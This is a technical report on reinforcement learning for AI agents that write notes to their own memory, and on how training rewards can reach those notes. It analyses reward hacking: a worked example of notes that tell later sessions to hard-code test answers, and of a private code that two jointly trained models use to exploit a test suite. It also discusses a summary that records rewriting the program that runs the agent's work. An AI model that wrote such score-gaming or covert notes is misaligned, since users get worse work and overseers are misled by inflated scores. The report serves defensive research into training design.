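# Training AI systems with memory so that reward does not flow through what they write

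## How reward reaches a note that an AI system writes to itself

Agent memory is the part of an AI system that carries information from one task to the next. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, works from the text in its input, which is gone when the task ends. The model keeps nothing from the task because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. Developers therefore let the system save text to a file or database and put some of that text back into the input later.

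Recent research uses reinforcement learning to teach a system what to save. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward whatever earned more. The natural reward for a saved text is how well later tasks go. But a text can raise the score of a later task without making the work any better, and a reward computed from the score does not distinguish such a text from a useful one. Researchers have developed several training designs that could weaken or break the link between later scores and the reward for saved text, most of them for problems unrelated to memory.

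### An assistant that keeps notes

According to Anthropic's documentation, each session with its coding assistant, Claude Code, starts with a fresh context window, the text the model can see at one time. As it works, the assistant writes notes for itself about the user's preferences and corrections, deadlines and decisions that do not appear in the code, and where to look things up. The notes are plain text files in a folder on the user's machine, listed in an index file. At the start of every conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The assistant opens the longer files when it needs them. Users can read, change or delete any of these files. If they don't, a note from March saying that the tests need a certain database running will still be there in June.

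A session is one run of the system, from its first input to its last output. The memory store is text or records that outlast a session and can enter the input of a later one. In this case, it is the folder. A note is a single entry that the system writes to the store. The writer is the model when it writes a note, and the reader is the model when it later uses one. In a product like Claude Code, the same model typically plays both parts, so the writer and reader share weights, though they don't have to. *Memory Type Varies* (2026), a paper on memory strategies for language-model agents, reports that research systems often pair the model that manages the memory with a separately trained model that answers questions from it.

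Besides writing and reading notes, real memory systems merge duplicates, settle contradictions and discard what is no longer useful. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage evolution and distinguishes it from formation and retrieval. The problem with reward already appears in the simplest case, where a note reaches the reader exactly as the writer left it.

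### The causal channel and the reward path

The purpose of a note is to change what later sessions do, and it has this effect whatever the training objective was. We call this the causal channel.

An AI system's notes carry risks even without training, because they can grow while the weights stay the same. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that a system with memory will accumulate beliefs and habits while in use, and that these may shift what it effectively aims at. Herd's examples range from knowing which folder certain reports belong in to skills for hiding the system's own actions. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent with the self-directed long-term memory the essay described. Claude Code's notes come fairly close, and they are on by default in local sessions.

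The reward path is the route by which a later session's score changes the training signal given to an earlier note. It exists only during training, and only if the developer builds it. A developer might run two sessions in a row, score the second, and count that score toward the writer's reward for the first. Another developer might score each session separately, so that the second score doesn't affect the reward for the first. The note influences the second session equally in both set-ups, but only the first set-up rewards the writer for that influence.

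Cutting the reward path removes the training pressure to write notes that earn reward by misleading their reader. But notes continue to influence the reader, so one that contains an honest mistake or repeats a user's bad instruction will still mislead.

A path from reward to a note can matter to users even if it exists only in training. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. A deployed system with frozen weights receives no reward, but it still acts as if it were optimizing its training reward, because its weights encode the habits it learned in training. A system that learned to write notes that raise its score will therefore write them for customers too.

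### What a policy gradient does to a note

Much of the reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods. The "policy" is the model being trained, considered as a rule for choosing actions. In the loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy produces responses, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer slightly adjusts the policy's weights based on the scores. This loop repeats many times.

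The adjustment itself is simple enough to write down. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the version known as REINFORCE, one of the earliest. The system runs through an episode, meaning one complete attempt, and the rewards along the way add up to a return, R. The weights then move in the direction

R × (sum over all actions in the episode of ∇ log π(action | situation)),

where π(action | situation) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. Actions that come before high returns grow more probable and actions that come before low returns grow less so. Every action in the episode carries the same factor R. In practice trainers usually subtract an average from R first, so that a merely middling return pushes nothing up.

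A note is a string of such actions, one for each word or fragment of a word, so the effect of training on it depends on what the developer counts in R. If the episode ends with session 1, R excludes the score of session 2. If it spans both sessions, R includes that score, which then multiplies the update for every word of the note. The formula doesn't account for how the note raised the score, so a tip for fooling the grader is rewarded as much as good information that raises the score by the same amount.

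Developers have a good reason for letting one episode span both the writing of a note and its later use. *Memory-R2* (2026) observes that the quality of a decision about what to store or edit shows only in how later tasks turn out. *Memory Type Varies* describes a family of systems built on this basis, including Memory-R1, in which a model issues commands to add, update or delete entries and is rewarded for the accuracy of later answers. Letting reward reach notes in this way is therefore standard practice in this line of research.

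The reward signal that reaches a note can be weak, though. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), which presents a model for writing long-term memories, notes that an early note may matter only if a much later question is about it, so most notes receive no direct evidence for or against them. When the trainer compares a small group of attempts with one another, the attempts often earn identical scores, and the update is then zero. A writer could therefore train for a long time with reward able to reach its notes and learn little from it, good or bad. This is some reason to doubt that score-gaming notes will appear quickly, but it is a poor reason to feel safe, because researchers in the area are trying to strengthen this very signal. *Memory-R2*, for example, proposes a way to assign credit more fairly across many sessions.

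### A graphical test for the incentive

Causal influence diagrams let us define when a training design gives the writer a reason to steer later sessions, without guessing what goes on inside the model. These diagrams represent a decision problem, using squares for decisions, diamonds for the quantities that the decision-maker is to maximize (utilities, or rewards), and other shapes for everything else. An arrow into a square shows what information is available to the decision-maker at the time of the decision. Any other arrow means that one thing causally affects another.

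*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains control incentives with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, which affects the test results the lecturer wants to improve, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive over it because the choice doesn't affect who gets ill. An older definition counted anything the agent would change if it could, even if it had no means of doing so. Under that definition, every chess program had an incentive over whether its opponent resigned immediately.

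Let U be the total utility, X a variable, and d a decision other than the one actually taken. U(X_d) is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under d while everything else responded to the actual decision. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can occur and some alternative d for which the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this more intuitively with two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it through everything except X. There is a control incentive if the first copy affects utility.

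Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram permits a control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility. Without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers, so ruling one out requires no calculation. A path shows only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, and whether the actual numbers do has to be checked separately. *Agent Incentives* (2021) develops the same idea under the fuller name "instrumental control incentive".

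Now draw the two-session case. The writer's choice of note is a square. An arrow leads from it to the memory store, another from the store to what session 2 does, and another from there to session 2's result. Two arrows leave the result, one to the measured score and one to the real value of the work for the user. A last arrow goes from the note straight to the small cost of writing it. When the developer trains on later scores, the cost and the measured score are diamonds. Real value is an ordinary circle, because no one has a way of feeding it into training. The path that matters is

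note → memory store → session 2's actions → session 2's result → measured score,

and the memory store sits in the middle of it. Suppose the developer now stops counting session 2's score in the writer's reward. Every arrow stays where it was, so the causal channel is intact, but the measured score is no longer one of the writer's diamonds, and no path through the store reaches a reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, recommend the method for just this purpose: different ways of training can give different diagrams, and a developer can look for the one with the better incentives.

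The test applies to one decision at a time, but session 2 contains decisions too, a difficulty that the drawing obscures. *Incentives from a causal perspective* discusses two ways to handle this. The first treats all the other decisions as following fixed rules. This describes a frozen reader, one whose weights do not change while the writer trains, so it is inaccurate if the reader keeps learning too. The second treats writer and reader as a single policy that makes all the decisions at once, but it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

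The same essay gives an example of how badly this can mislead. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions and is rewarded according to the predictions of a second (the critic), which learns to predict the real reward. A diagram of the actor alone shows no path from its action through the state of the world to its own reward. The actor still behaves as if there were one, because the critic's predictions track what happens to the world. Similarly, a diagram that shows no path from a system's notes to its reward is weak evidence that reward doesn't flow through them if another part of the training set-up still learns from later scores.

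### Four notes

In an invented example, a coding assistant fixes a bug in session 1 and may leave one note. In session 2 it builds a new feature, and an automatic test suite scores the result from 0 to 1. The work's real value to the user is measured on the same scale. The note doesn't affect session 1's score, so the calculation can ignore that score.

The assistant can leave the store empty or write one of three kinds of note. A factual note could record which database the tests need. A gaming note lets any reader know that the suite checks only a handful of cases and that hard-coding their answers will pass. A code note is a harmless-looking phrase that works as a private signal. A reader trained alongside the writer has learned to respond to it by exploiting the suite even more thoroughly, but it means nothing to any other reader. Writing any note carries a penalty of 0.01.

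| Note | Measured score of session 2 | Real value of session 2 | Score minus writing cost | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Factual | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Gaming | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Code, reader trained alongside the writer | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Code, any other reader | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |

The measured score is an outcome reward, which is based on what happened after an action. Approval, in the last column, is an overseer's judgement of an action, made without seeing its consequences. This overseer likes the factual note, is slightly fooled by the gaming note and sees no value in the code note. Plain outcome training does not use approval, but some of the alternatives depend on it.

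When the writer and reader are trained together on outcome reward, the code note gets the highest return, 0.94. The control incentive is also present in this case, not just possible in theory. If the deduction for the code note stays the same and only the store's contents change to what they would have been had the writer left it empty, the return drops from 0.94 to 0.49.

The gradient's effect is slightly worse than the ranking suggests. Suppose the writer begins by choosing each of the four notes equally often, the reader already responds to the code, and the trainer compares each return with the average, 0.755. The code note's return is 0.185 above the average and the gaming note's is 0.135 above, so training makes both more probable. The factual note's return is 0.065 below the average, so training makes it *less* probable, though it is the only one of the four that helps the user.

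With a frozen reader that has never learned the code, the code note loses its advantage and the gaming note earns the highest reward, 0.89. The average reward is now 0.6425, and at first the writer chooses the factual note slightly more often. As the writer shifts toward the gaming note, the average rises above 0.69 and the writer begins to choose the factual note less often.

Training may never find the code, because the phrase increases reward only after the reader has learned to respond to it. Until then it returns 0.49, less than anything else in the table, so training could easily eliminate it before a convention forms. Although the code note has the highest possible outcome reward, an actual training run might well stop at the gaming note. The user gets 0.40 in either case, which is worse than if the assistant had written nothing. The nearest support in the memory literature is a remark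 in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* that training the answering model together with the memory can raise accuracy while the stored notes remain incomplete or noisy. That is a much milder failure than a private code, but it does show that a jointly trained pair's score can be a poor measure of the quality of what they store. When the writer and reader share weights, they are trained jointly unless the developer sets aside a frozen copy.

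The test suite is at fault here, and better scoring would be useful under any design. Had the suite measured real value, the same reward path would have favoured the factual note, whose real value is 0.69, against 0.50 for the empty note and 0.39 for the gaming note. But the gaming note beats the factual one as soon as its *score* exceeds 0.70, however low its real value is, so the suite would have to be sound against every note the writer might produce. Memory also makes a gap in the scoring more harmful, because one session that happens to find the gap can pass it on to all later sessions.

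### Two questions for any design

A developer can block the path from reward to a note at several points. They can stop credit at the session boundary. They can also run later sessions on a fixed memory, which stays constant while the trainer scores them, or on a counterfactual memory, the one that would have existed if a default writer, or nobody, had written the note. Some proposals count an action's effects only along permitted routes (path-specific effects). These proposals treat something like the memory store as a delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Others reward notes based on approval instead of outcomes.

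The first question about any such design is whether it removes the control incentive, which remains if the writer can still earn more reward through its note's effect on later sessions. The path test gives a first answer, and the gaming and code notes check it. The code note is especially useful because it exposes designs that seem to remove the incentive only as long as the reader doesn't change.

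It also matters whether anything still pushes the writer toward the factual note. Deleting the memory store removes the incentive completely, but every second session is then worth 0.50 to the user instead of a possible 0.70.

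## Memory-R1 and MGPO: rewarding a note for its later use

The most direct way to train a model to write useful notes is to run the later sessions that use them, score those sessions, and use the score as the writer's reward. Memory researchers have trained systems this way since at least 2025, and some makers of coding assistants now do something close to it within a single long task. These designs deliberately let reward flow from later sessions back to the notes, and much of the recent work on them is meant to make that reward more informative.

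### A memory manager and a frozen answerer

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two models. For each new fact in a long conversation, a Memory Manager looks at the related entries in the memory store, then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. When a question arrives later, an Answer Agent receives the 60 entries that best match it, picks out the relevant ones and answers. In one example, a user adopts a dog called Buddy and later a second dog called Scout. An untrained manager took this for a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy. The trained manager updated that entry to cover both dogs.

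The training data contain no labels for the right operation. After the manager acts, the Answer Agent, whose weights stay frozen, answers a question from the resulting store. The manager earns a reward only if that answer exactly matches the reference answer. It has no other source of reward, so it learns what to store entirely from whether the Answer Agent answers correctly.

Training used only 152 questions. The trained pair scored 45.0 F1 on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about them. F1 here measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. Mem0, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, scored 30.4. A version trained to imitate GPT-5, with no outcome reward, scored 42.8. At least on this benchmark, a system can get most of the benefit without a reward path if it has a stronger model to imitate.

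An answer key leaves little room for notes that game the reward, since the score rises only when more answers are right, but a looser scorer leaves more. When Yan and colleagues trained the Answer Agent on another model's verdicts instead of exact matches, its score from that model rose from 57.5 to 63.6, while its F1 fell from 41.1 to 33.7. The agent had learned to give long, descriptive answers where "Yes" would have been enough. This case is harmless, since the answers were often correct, and it concerns answers rather than notes, but it shows how readily outcome training teaches a model to produce whatever its scorer rates highly.

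The Answer Agent is frozen while the manager trains, then trains in a separate phase on memories that the trained manager has built. Yan and colleagues present this as an advantage because each model has a stable partner while it learns, and the two can still adapt to each other over alternating phases. They suggest training both at once as a next step.

### One model that writes and reads

Zhang, Gui and colleagues took that step in *Learning to Remember* (February 2026) with a single model that does both jobs. The model reads a long text in chunks, running one session per chunk in which it adds, changes or deletes titled entries in a store. After the last chunk, it answers questions in separate sessions, using the store and a search tool over the original text. It doesn't see the questions while it is writing, so it can't tailor the store to any one of them.

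For each text, the trainer samples 16 attempts at building a memory and puts the same M questions to every finished memory. Each memory session then receives

reward = 0.5 × (share of its tool calls that were valid) + (average outcome of the M question sessions).

The average is the same for every memory session in an attempt, including sessions whose entries weren't involved in any question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is imprecise and suggest that judging individual edits would need finer-grained or counterfactual attribution.

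Reinforcement learning with this method raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's average score across 13 benchmarks from 59.7 to 75.9. Averaging over questions should discourage entries that help with one question at the expense of the rest. But it does not protect against an entry that exploits a weakness common to all the questions, because such an entry raises every term in the average.

### Summaries inside a long task

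Coding assistants face a similar problem on a shorter timescale. When a long programming task overflows the context window, the assistant summarizes its work and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. The summary normally serves only the current task, so it is not a note in the sense used here, but the model writes it for its own later use and a trainer can reward it in the same way.

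Cursor's March 2026 post *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how the code editor company trains its model to summarize its own work. One training run can contain several stretches of work linked by summaries, and the final reward applies to every token the model produced along the chain, including the summaries. Training therefore makes summaries more probable if they led to success and less probable if they lost something important. Compared with a carefully tuned prompt for an untrained summarizer, this method halved the error caused by compaction and used a fifth of the tokens.

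The post reproduces one such summary, from a test in which the model had to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor. Under a heading marked as important for "the other assistant", the summary records that the model had rewritten parts of `vm.js`, the program the user had supplied to run the result. The stated reason, that the original ran out of memory, is innocent. But a summary can evidently carry forward changes to the program that runs the finished work, and in training the final reward would reinforce a line like that along with all the others.

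OpenAI had announced a model trained for compaction some months earlier. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained" to work across multiple context windows. That does not show whether the summaries receive the final reward, since a developer could train across windows and withhold the reward from the summaries.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model that works from its own summaries. In the full version, summaries and ordinary actions share one reward for completing the task. In the comparison version, the words of the summaries receive no training signal. Three of the researchers were interns at Z.AI, which used the method in training GLM-5.2.

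| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| trained, summaries unrewarded | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| trained, summaries rewarded | 56.0 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| trained, summaries unrewarded | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| trained, summaries rewarded | 66.4 | 26.2 |

The scores are percentages of tasks solved with compaction switched on. Without any reward for the summaries, most of the improvement remains on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bug fixes in real software projects, but almost none remains on Terminal-Bench, which consists of difficult command-line tasks. So the loss from withholding reward from a model's messages to itself seems to depend heavily on the task. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of rewarding summaries, because the same weights produce actions and summaries,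 and training on the actions alone also made the summaries shorter. Rewarded summaries grew longer and more detailed.

Several groups say that a single reward for a whole run is a poor training signal. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the only signal is whether the final code passes the task's tests, and it covers the code, the decision to compact, the summary and all the work that follows. *RECAP* (2026) argues that such a reward obscures the effect of any single compaction, and adds a signal that evaluates each one directly. Cursor describes the same problem in training its later model, Composer 2.5, where a single run can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens.

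Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *SuffiCE* that when a task fails, it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone whether the summary or a later decision caused the failure. They let the agent continue for a while with its full context, record its actions, and then calculate how probable those actions would have been given only the summary. The summary earns a local reward if the actions remain probable. This reward favours summaries that preserve the agent's behaviour over summaries that improve its score, so it is less troubling than the outcome reward it supplements.

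### Memory Gain

*Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, September 2026) proposes the most careful answer so far to how much credit a note deserves, a method called Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO). A writer goes through a document chunk by chunk and rewrites a short memory after each one. A frozen reader receives the memory along with a chunk and extracts information from it. In this report's terms, each of the reader's runs on a chunk is a session, and each version of the memory is a note that replaces the one before.

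It is hard to credit a memory's usefulness to its latest rewrite, because the memory may be useful for what it already contained. If the tenth version helps the reader, the useful information may have been added in the third. Tang and colleagues found that once an untrained writer had built up some memory, a rewrite barely changed how useful the memory was.

They therefore define F(t, j) as the expected score of the reader on chunk j when it has version t of the memory. Version 0 is empty, and the document has N chunks. The Memory Gain of rewrite t compares the new version with the old one on the current chunk and all later ones:

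MG(t) = sum over j from t to N of [F(t, j) − F(t−1, j)].

A rewrite also affects what later rewrites have to work with, so the return used to train rewrite t adds up its own gain and all the gains after it:

G(t) = MG(t) + MG(t+1) + … + MG(N).

A document with two chunks shows what this amounts to. The gains are

MG(1) = F(1,1) − F(0,1) + F(1,2) − F(0,2),

MG(2) = F(2,2) − F(1,2).

When the trainer adds them to get the return for the first rewrite, F(1,2) cancels:

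G(1) = F(1,1) + F(2,2) − [F(0,1) + F(0,2)].

The first two terms are the reader's actual scores as it works through the document, and the bracket is what it would have scored with an empty memory. The same cancellation happens for any number of chunks, so the return is the sum of the actual scores from chunk t onward minus Φ(t), where Φ(t) is what the old memory would have scored on those chunks if it had been left unchanged.

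Since the writer had the old memory before it began the new one, Φ(t) does not depend on what it now writes. This is the step that matters for incentives. In the policy gradient, the trainer multiplies the return by ∇ log π(note), the direction that makes the note more probable. The subtracted term therefore contributes, on average,

Φ(t) × sum over all possible notes of π(note) × ∇ log π(note).

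The product π × ∇ log π is just ∇π, the change in the probability itself. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero, and the whole expression is zero. Tang and colleagues conclude that MGPO has the same expected policy gradient as training on the plain sum of later scores. (The proof concerns the expected gradient of the objective. The actual updates also involve clipping and rescaling, and it doesn't cover those.)

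With an untrained writer, the subtraction lowered the variance of the gradient estimate by 24.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 6.4 to 42.6 percent).

### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

MGPO does not remove the incentive to steer later sessions, even though it compares the actual memory with one that would have existed otherwise. Tang and colleagues offer reassurance by proving that the objective is unchanged, but it follows that any incentive in the objective is unchanged too.

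Counterfactual *credit* rewards the writer for the difference its note makes to a later session's score. The later session reads the note, and the trainer scores the result and subtracts the score the session would have had without the note. Counterfactual *evaluation* uses the score without the note as the reward, so the writer gets no reward for that difference.

The four-note example shows the gap. Suppose the store is empty before session 1, and the reader is frozen and has never learned the code. Session 2 would then score 0.50 without a note, and writing any note carries a penalty of 0.01.

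| Note | Plain outcome reward | Counterfactual credit | Counterfactual evaluation | Real value of session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Factual | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Gaming | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Code | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Counterfactual credit lowers every entry in the first column by 0.50, so the gaming note still ranks first, 0.20 ahead of the factual note. The formal test for a control incentive gives the same result. If the gaming note's writing cost is kept but the contents of the store are replaced with what an empty note would have left, the return falls from 0.39 to −0.01. In the influence diagram, the subtracted score is a new node with no arrow from the note, so the path from the note through the store to the measured score remains.

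The factual note has a positive gain of 0.19, but it still becomes less likely once the writer starts to favor the gaming note, as it does under plain outcome reward. This happens because MGPO also compares each return with a running average for that position in the document. If anything, lower noise should help a writer find the gaming note sooner, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Counterfactual evaluation has the opposite problem. It removes the gaming note's advantage, but it makes all three written notes equally unattractive, so the small penalty for writing makes writing nothing the best option.

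### What MGPO learned to keep

Tang and colleagues tested MGPO on SciREX, a set of scientific papers in which annotators marked the methods, tasks, datasets and metrics and the relations among them. The writer model had 8 billion parameters, the frozen reader had 14 billion, and the memory held at most 256 tokens. F1 here combines the share of the reader's extractions that are correct with the share of all correct items that it finds.

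Training raised F1 from 37.8 to 51.3 for entity clusters, which are groups of mentions of the same thing, and from 15.5 to 26.5 for relations. Without any memory, the same reader scored 40.0 and 18.0, so the untrained writer's notes had lowered its scores. Training also shrank the average memory from 202 tokens to 43. On relations, most of the improvement came from making fewer false claims. Precision doubled from 10.0 to 20.8, while the share of true relations found rose only from 34.0 to 36.8.

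For example, one of the documents is a paper that introduces a training method called OHEM and reports results on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. The writer noted the link between OHEM and the dataset after the first chunk and kept the note unchanged for the next three. The fourth chunk mentions OHEM and a software framework, Caffe, but not the dataset. The reader linked OHEM to the dataset when it had the memory, but produced two false relations involving Caffe when it didn't.

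The gains were much smaller on website privacy policies, which the writer had not trained on. Scores rose from 38.4 to 39.2 for clusters and from 21.3 to 22.9 for relations. This is still some evidence that the writer learned a general habit of keeping what matters. However, these results don't test whether the writer would leave notes that help game the scorer. The scorer compares the reader's output with human annotations, so getting a high score is nearly the same as extracting the information well. The risk of gaming is higher for a coding agent graded by a test suite.

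Tang and colleagues also trained writers on four different returns:

| Variant | Return for rewrite t |
|---|---|
| TERMINAL | one score for the whole document |
| FACTUAL | actual scores on chunk t and all later chunks |
| MYOPIC | for chunk t and each later chunk, the immediate gain from that chunk's own rewrite |
| FULL | Memory Gains of rewrite t and all later rewrites |

FULL, which is MGPO itself, was the only variant that consistently beat having no memory on both tasks. FULL and FACTUAL have the same expected gradient, so FULL's advantage suggests that noise is a serious obstacle in this kind of training. Another comparison supports this. When Memory Gain was kept but each attempt was judged against seven others instead of a running average, F1 dropped to 45.5 and 20.1, and training took more than five times as many GPU-hours.

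MYOPIC looks like a test of what happens when reward stops flowing back from later sessions, and its weak showing might seem to bode ill for designs that cut the reward path. It is an imperfect stand-in. With two chunks, the MYOPIC return for the first rewrite is

[F(1,1) − F(0,1)] + [F(2,2) − F(1,2)].

A design that cut off later reward would stop after the first bracket, but MYOPIC includes the second. If the first memory would help with chunk 2, F(1,2) is higher, which lowers the first rewrite's reward. If the second rewrite preserves the helpful information, F(2,2) rises too and the two effects cancel. So the first rewrite earns nothing for future help that survives and loses reward for future help that the next rewrite discards. This is an odd incentive for a writer, and it makes MYOPIC weak evidence about designs that do cut off later reward. Even in those designs, the writer would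 still have a reason to influence the reader, because the first bracket depends on how the reader scores with the new memory.

### Training the reader as well

A frozen reader makes the code note ineffective, so it matters what is lost by keeping the reader frozen. Tang and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model as both writer and reader. They also paired the writer trained against the frozen 14-billion-parameter reader with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that had played no part in the writer's training.

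| 8-billion-parameter reader | Clusters, no memory | Clusters, with memory | Relations, no memory | Relations, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the writer | 44.7 | 44.9 | 17.5 | 20.1 |
| Separate | 34.3 | 44.5 | 12.8 | 20.4 |

With memory, the two arrangements score about the same, within the variation between runs, so little seems lost by not training the reader. But the jointly trained reader was already good without memory, and the notes added only 0.2 points on clusters and 2.6 on relations, compared with 10.2 and 7.6 for the separate reader. Joint training apparently taught the skill to the reader itself, leaving less for the notes to improve.

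Zhang and colleagues found a much larger drop in the average, 11.2 points (from 75.9 to 64.7), when they trained memory-writing and question-answering in two separate stages. A difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. MGPO's reader gets the whole memory in its input, while theirs has to look entries up by title, which it will do better if it has learned how the writer chooses titles. A shared convention about titles is harmless, but training would reward a private code in the same way, so a higher joint score doesn't show which of the two the writer and reader have learned.

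Swapping readers gives better evidence, because a private code would help only a reader that could decode it. The writer trained with MGPO improved the results of six readers from four model families, including Llama and Phi models it had not encountered in training. The Phi model's result on clusters rose from 38.3 to 46.6. The writer's notes therefore evidently don't rely on a private code.

This protection holds only if the reader stays frozen throughout training. If the phases alternate, as in Memory-R1, a code could in principle form while the reader is being trained, although the writer's own phase would tend to eliminate the phrase before then. The gaming note doesn't depend on the reader learning a code, and it will keep working when the developer swaps in a different reader.

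## Stop-gradients: ending credit at the session boundary

A developer can stop training from favouring the gaming note by no longer counting scores from later sessions toward the notes. Credit then ends at the session boundary, and the reader and the memory store stay unchanged. Neural-network programmers normally use a stop-gradient for this, but text memory needs a different version of it.

### Passing the value, blocking the derivative

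To train a neural network, a program works backward from the error and computes a derivative for every weight: how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A stop-gradient is an instruction placed at one point in the network. Going forward, the number at that point passes through unchanged. Going backward, the program treats the derivative there as zero:

stop_grad(x) = x, but d stop_grad(x)/dx = 0.

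A simple network might have two weights, a and b. It multiplies an input x by a to produce a memory m, then multiplies m by b to produce an answer. The error is (b × m − y)², where y is the correct answer. If x = 1, a = 2, b = 3 and y = 5, the memory is 2, the answer is 6 and the error is 1. The derivative of the error is 4 for b and 6 for a, so training adjusts both. If the second step uses stop_grad(m) instead of m, the answer is still 6 and the derivative for b is still 4, but the derivative for a is 0. Training on this error therefore no longer changes how the network makes the memory, although the memory still affects the answer as before.

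A model of brain circuits in *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* uses the device in its training objective, which is to minimize

‖f(c) − stop_grad(z)‖².

f(c) is the network's prediction, and z is its own internal representation of what came next. The stop-gradient ensures that training on the error changes only the prediction. Without it, the network could also reduce the error by making its representations easier to predict, in the extreme by giving everything the same one.

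### The version for text

A stop-gradient placed on a written note would block nothing, because no derivative passes through sampled text. The model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word and drawing one. A tiny change in the weights shifts the probabilities, but the words drawn either stay the same or change outright, so the later score cannot be differentiated through them. Credit reaches the note through the return that weights its words in the policy gradient, so the designer has to leave later sessions' rewards out of that return.

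Let S₁ and S₂ be the scores of the two sessions. Let G₁ and G₂ be the sums of ∇ log π over the words that the model generated in each, with the note's words in G₁. Then

one episode: update = (S₁ + S₂) × (G₁ + G₂)

credit cut at the boundary: update = S₁ × G₁ + S₂ × G₂.

The terms S₁ × G₂ and S₂ × G₁ disappear. The first only added noise, since nothing in session 2 can change a score from session 1. The second carried reward from session 2 back to session 1.

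A stricter version also withholds S₁ from the note by masking the note's words, which means giving them a weight of zero. *MCPDisCo* (2026), on training agents that use software tools, does something similar within a single task. It marks each generated word as either reasoning or action, then applies one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the actions. The paper claims only that masking removes *direct* attribution of one reward to the other kind of word.

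Cutting credit should also mean that good notes are penalized less for errors in other notes. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* observes that when every entry in a store receives the same final score, a single bad entry causes the correct ones to be penalized too.

The cut is easy to get wrong in code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says to train only on words the model produced, never on tool outputs or retrieved passages. At the start of session 2, a note sits in the input like a retrieved passage, but the model wrote it in session 1. If the mask that selects words for training goes by who wrote them, S₂ will multiply the note's words, and training will reinforce such notes whenever session 2 goes well. The mask has to go by which session generated each word instead. The guide recommends checking that the mask is as long as the transcript, contains only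 zeros and ones, and leaves something to train on, but a mask that goes by author would pass all three checks.

### Optimizing in one direction

For some tasks, we want credit to end at the session boundary, even though sessions trained for their joint score could usually score higher. *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) starts from the case of prediction. When beliefs and reality don't match, the beliefs should change, but a measure of accuracy improves just as much if reality changes to fit the beliefs. Demski asks how training can improve accuracy only by changing the beliefs.

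Demski connects two ways of talking about this. "Stop-gradients", a colleague's term, fits a picture from game theory. At a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best reply to the others', which Demski writes as

a* = argmax over a of f(a, a*).

A player's strategy affects the payoff f through the player's own actions and through how other players act because they know the strategy. The player maximizes over the first effect and takes the second as given. Evan Hubinger's term "myopia" describes training that rewards whatever does best in the current round, even at the expense of later rounds. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known for going straight would win more often, but training on each round separately never teaches a driver to build that reputation.

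Demski's answer to the puzzle is that ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from questions with known answers, already works in one direction. It does not reward an answer for making later questions easier. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. The loss on the earlier question counts against whatever part of the network produced the worse answer, but the gain on the later question goes to whatever part answers it, which may be a different part that did not incur the loss. Demski compares such parts to parasites, which spread the reward around until the manipulative part gets too little to survive. Reinforcement learning differs because it credits an action for how it helps later on. Cutting credit at the session boundary makes it behave like supervised learning between sessions, while actions still get credit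 for their later effects within a session.

The argument covers only influence on *later* questions. In a reply to Demski, Wei Dai pointed out that a model could still manipulate the loss on the current question, for instance with an output that triggers a flaw in the program processing it. In the memory setting, the model can still game its session 1 score during session 1, and it can use a note to do so if the grader for that session reads the notes.

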